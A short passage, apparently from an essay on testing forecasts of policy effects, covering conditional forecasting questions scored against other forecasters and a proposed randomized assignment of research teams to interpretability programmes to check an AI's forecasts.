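The forecast is nearly twice as high with a mandate, even though the mandate saves lives. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. This is the right question for deciding whether to adopt the policy, but nobody can observe the same country both with and without it, so the researchers score the answers against those of other forecasters.

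A research funder could sometimes run a better test by assigning teams at random. If it had 20 similar teams and randomly assigned ten to each interpretability programme, the stronger researchers would be unlikely to all end up in one. The funder could then score an AI's forecasts of how the two groups will differ after a year. This would test whether the AI can predict the effect of choosing one programme over the other for that year, but inferring outcomes in 2036 from the first-year results would still depend on the same weak links.
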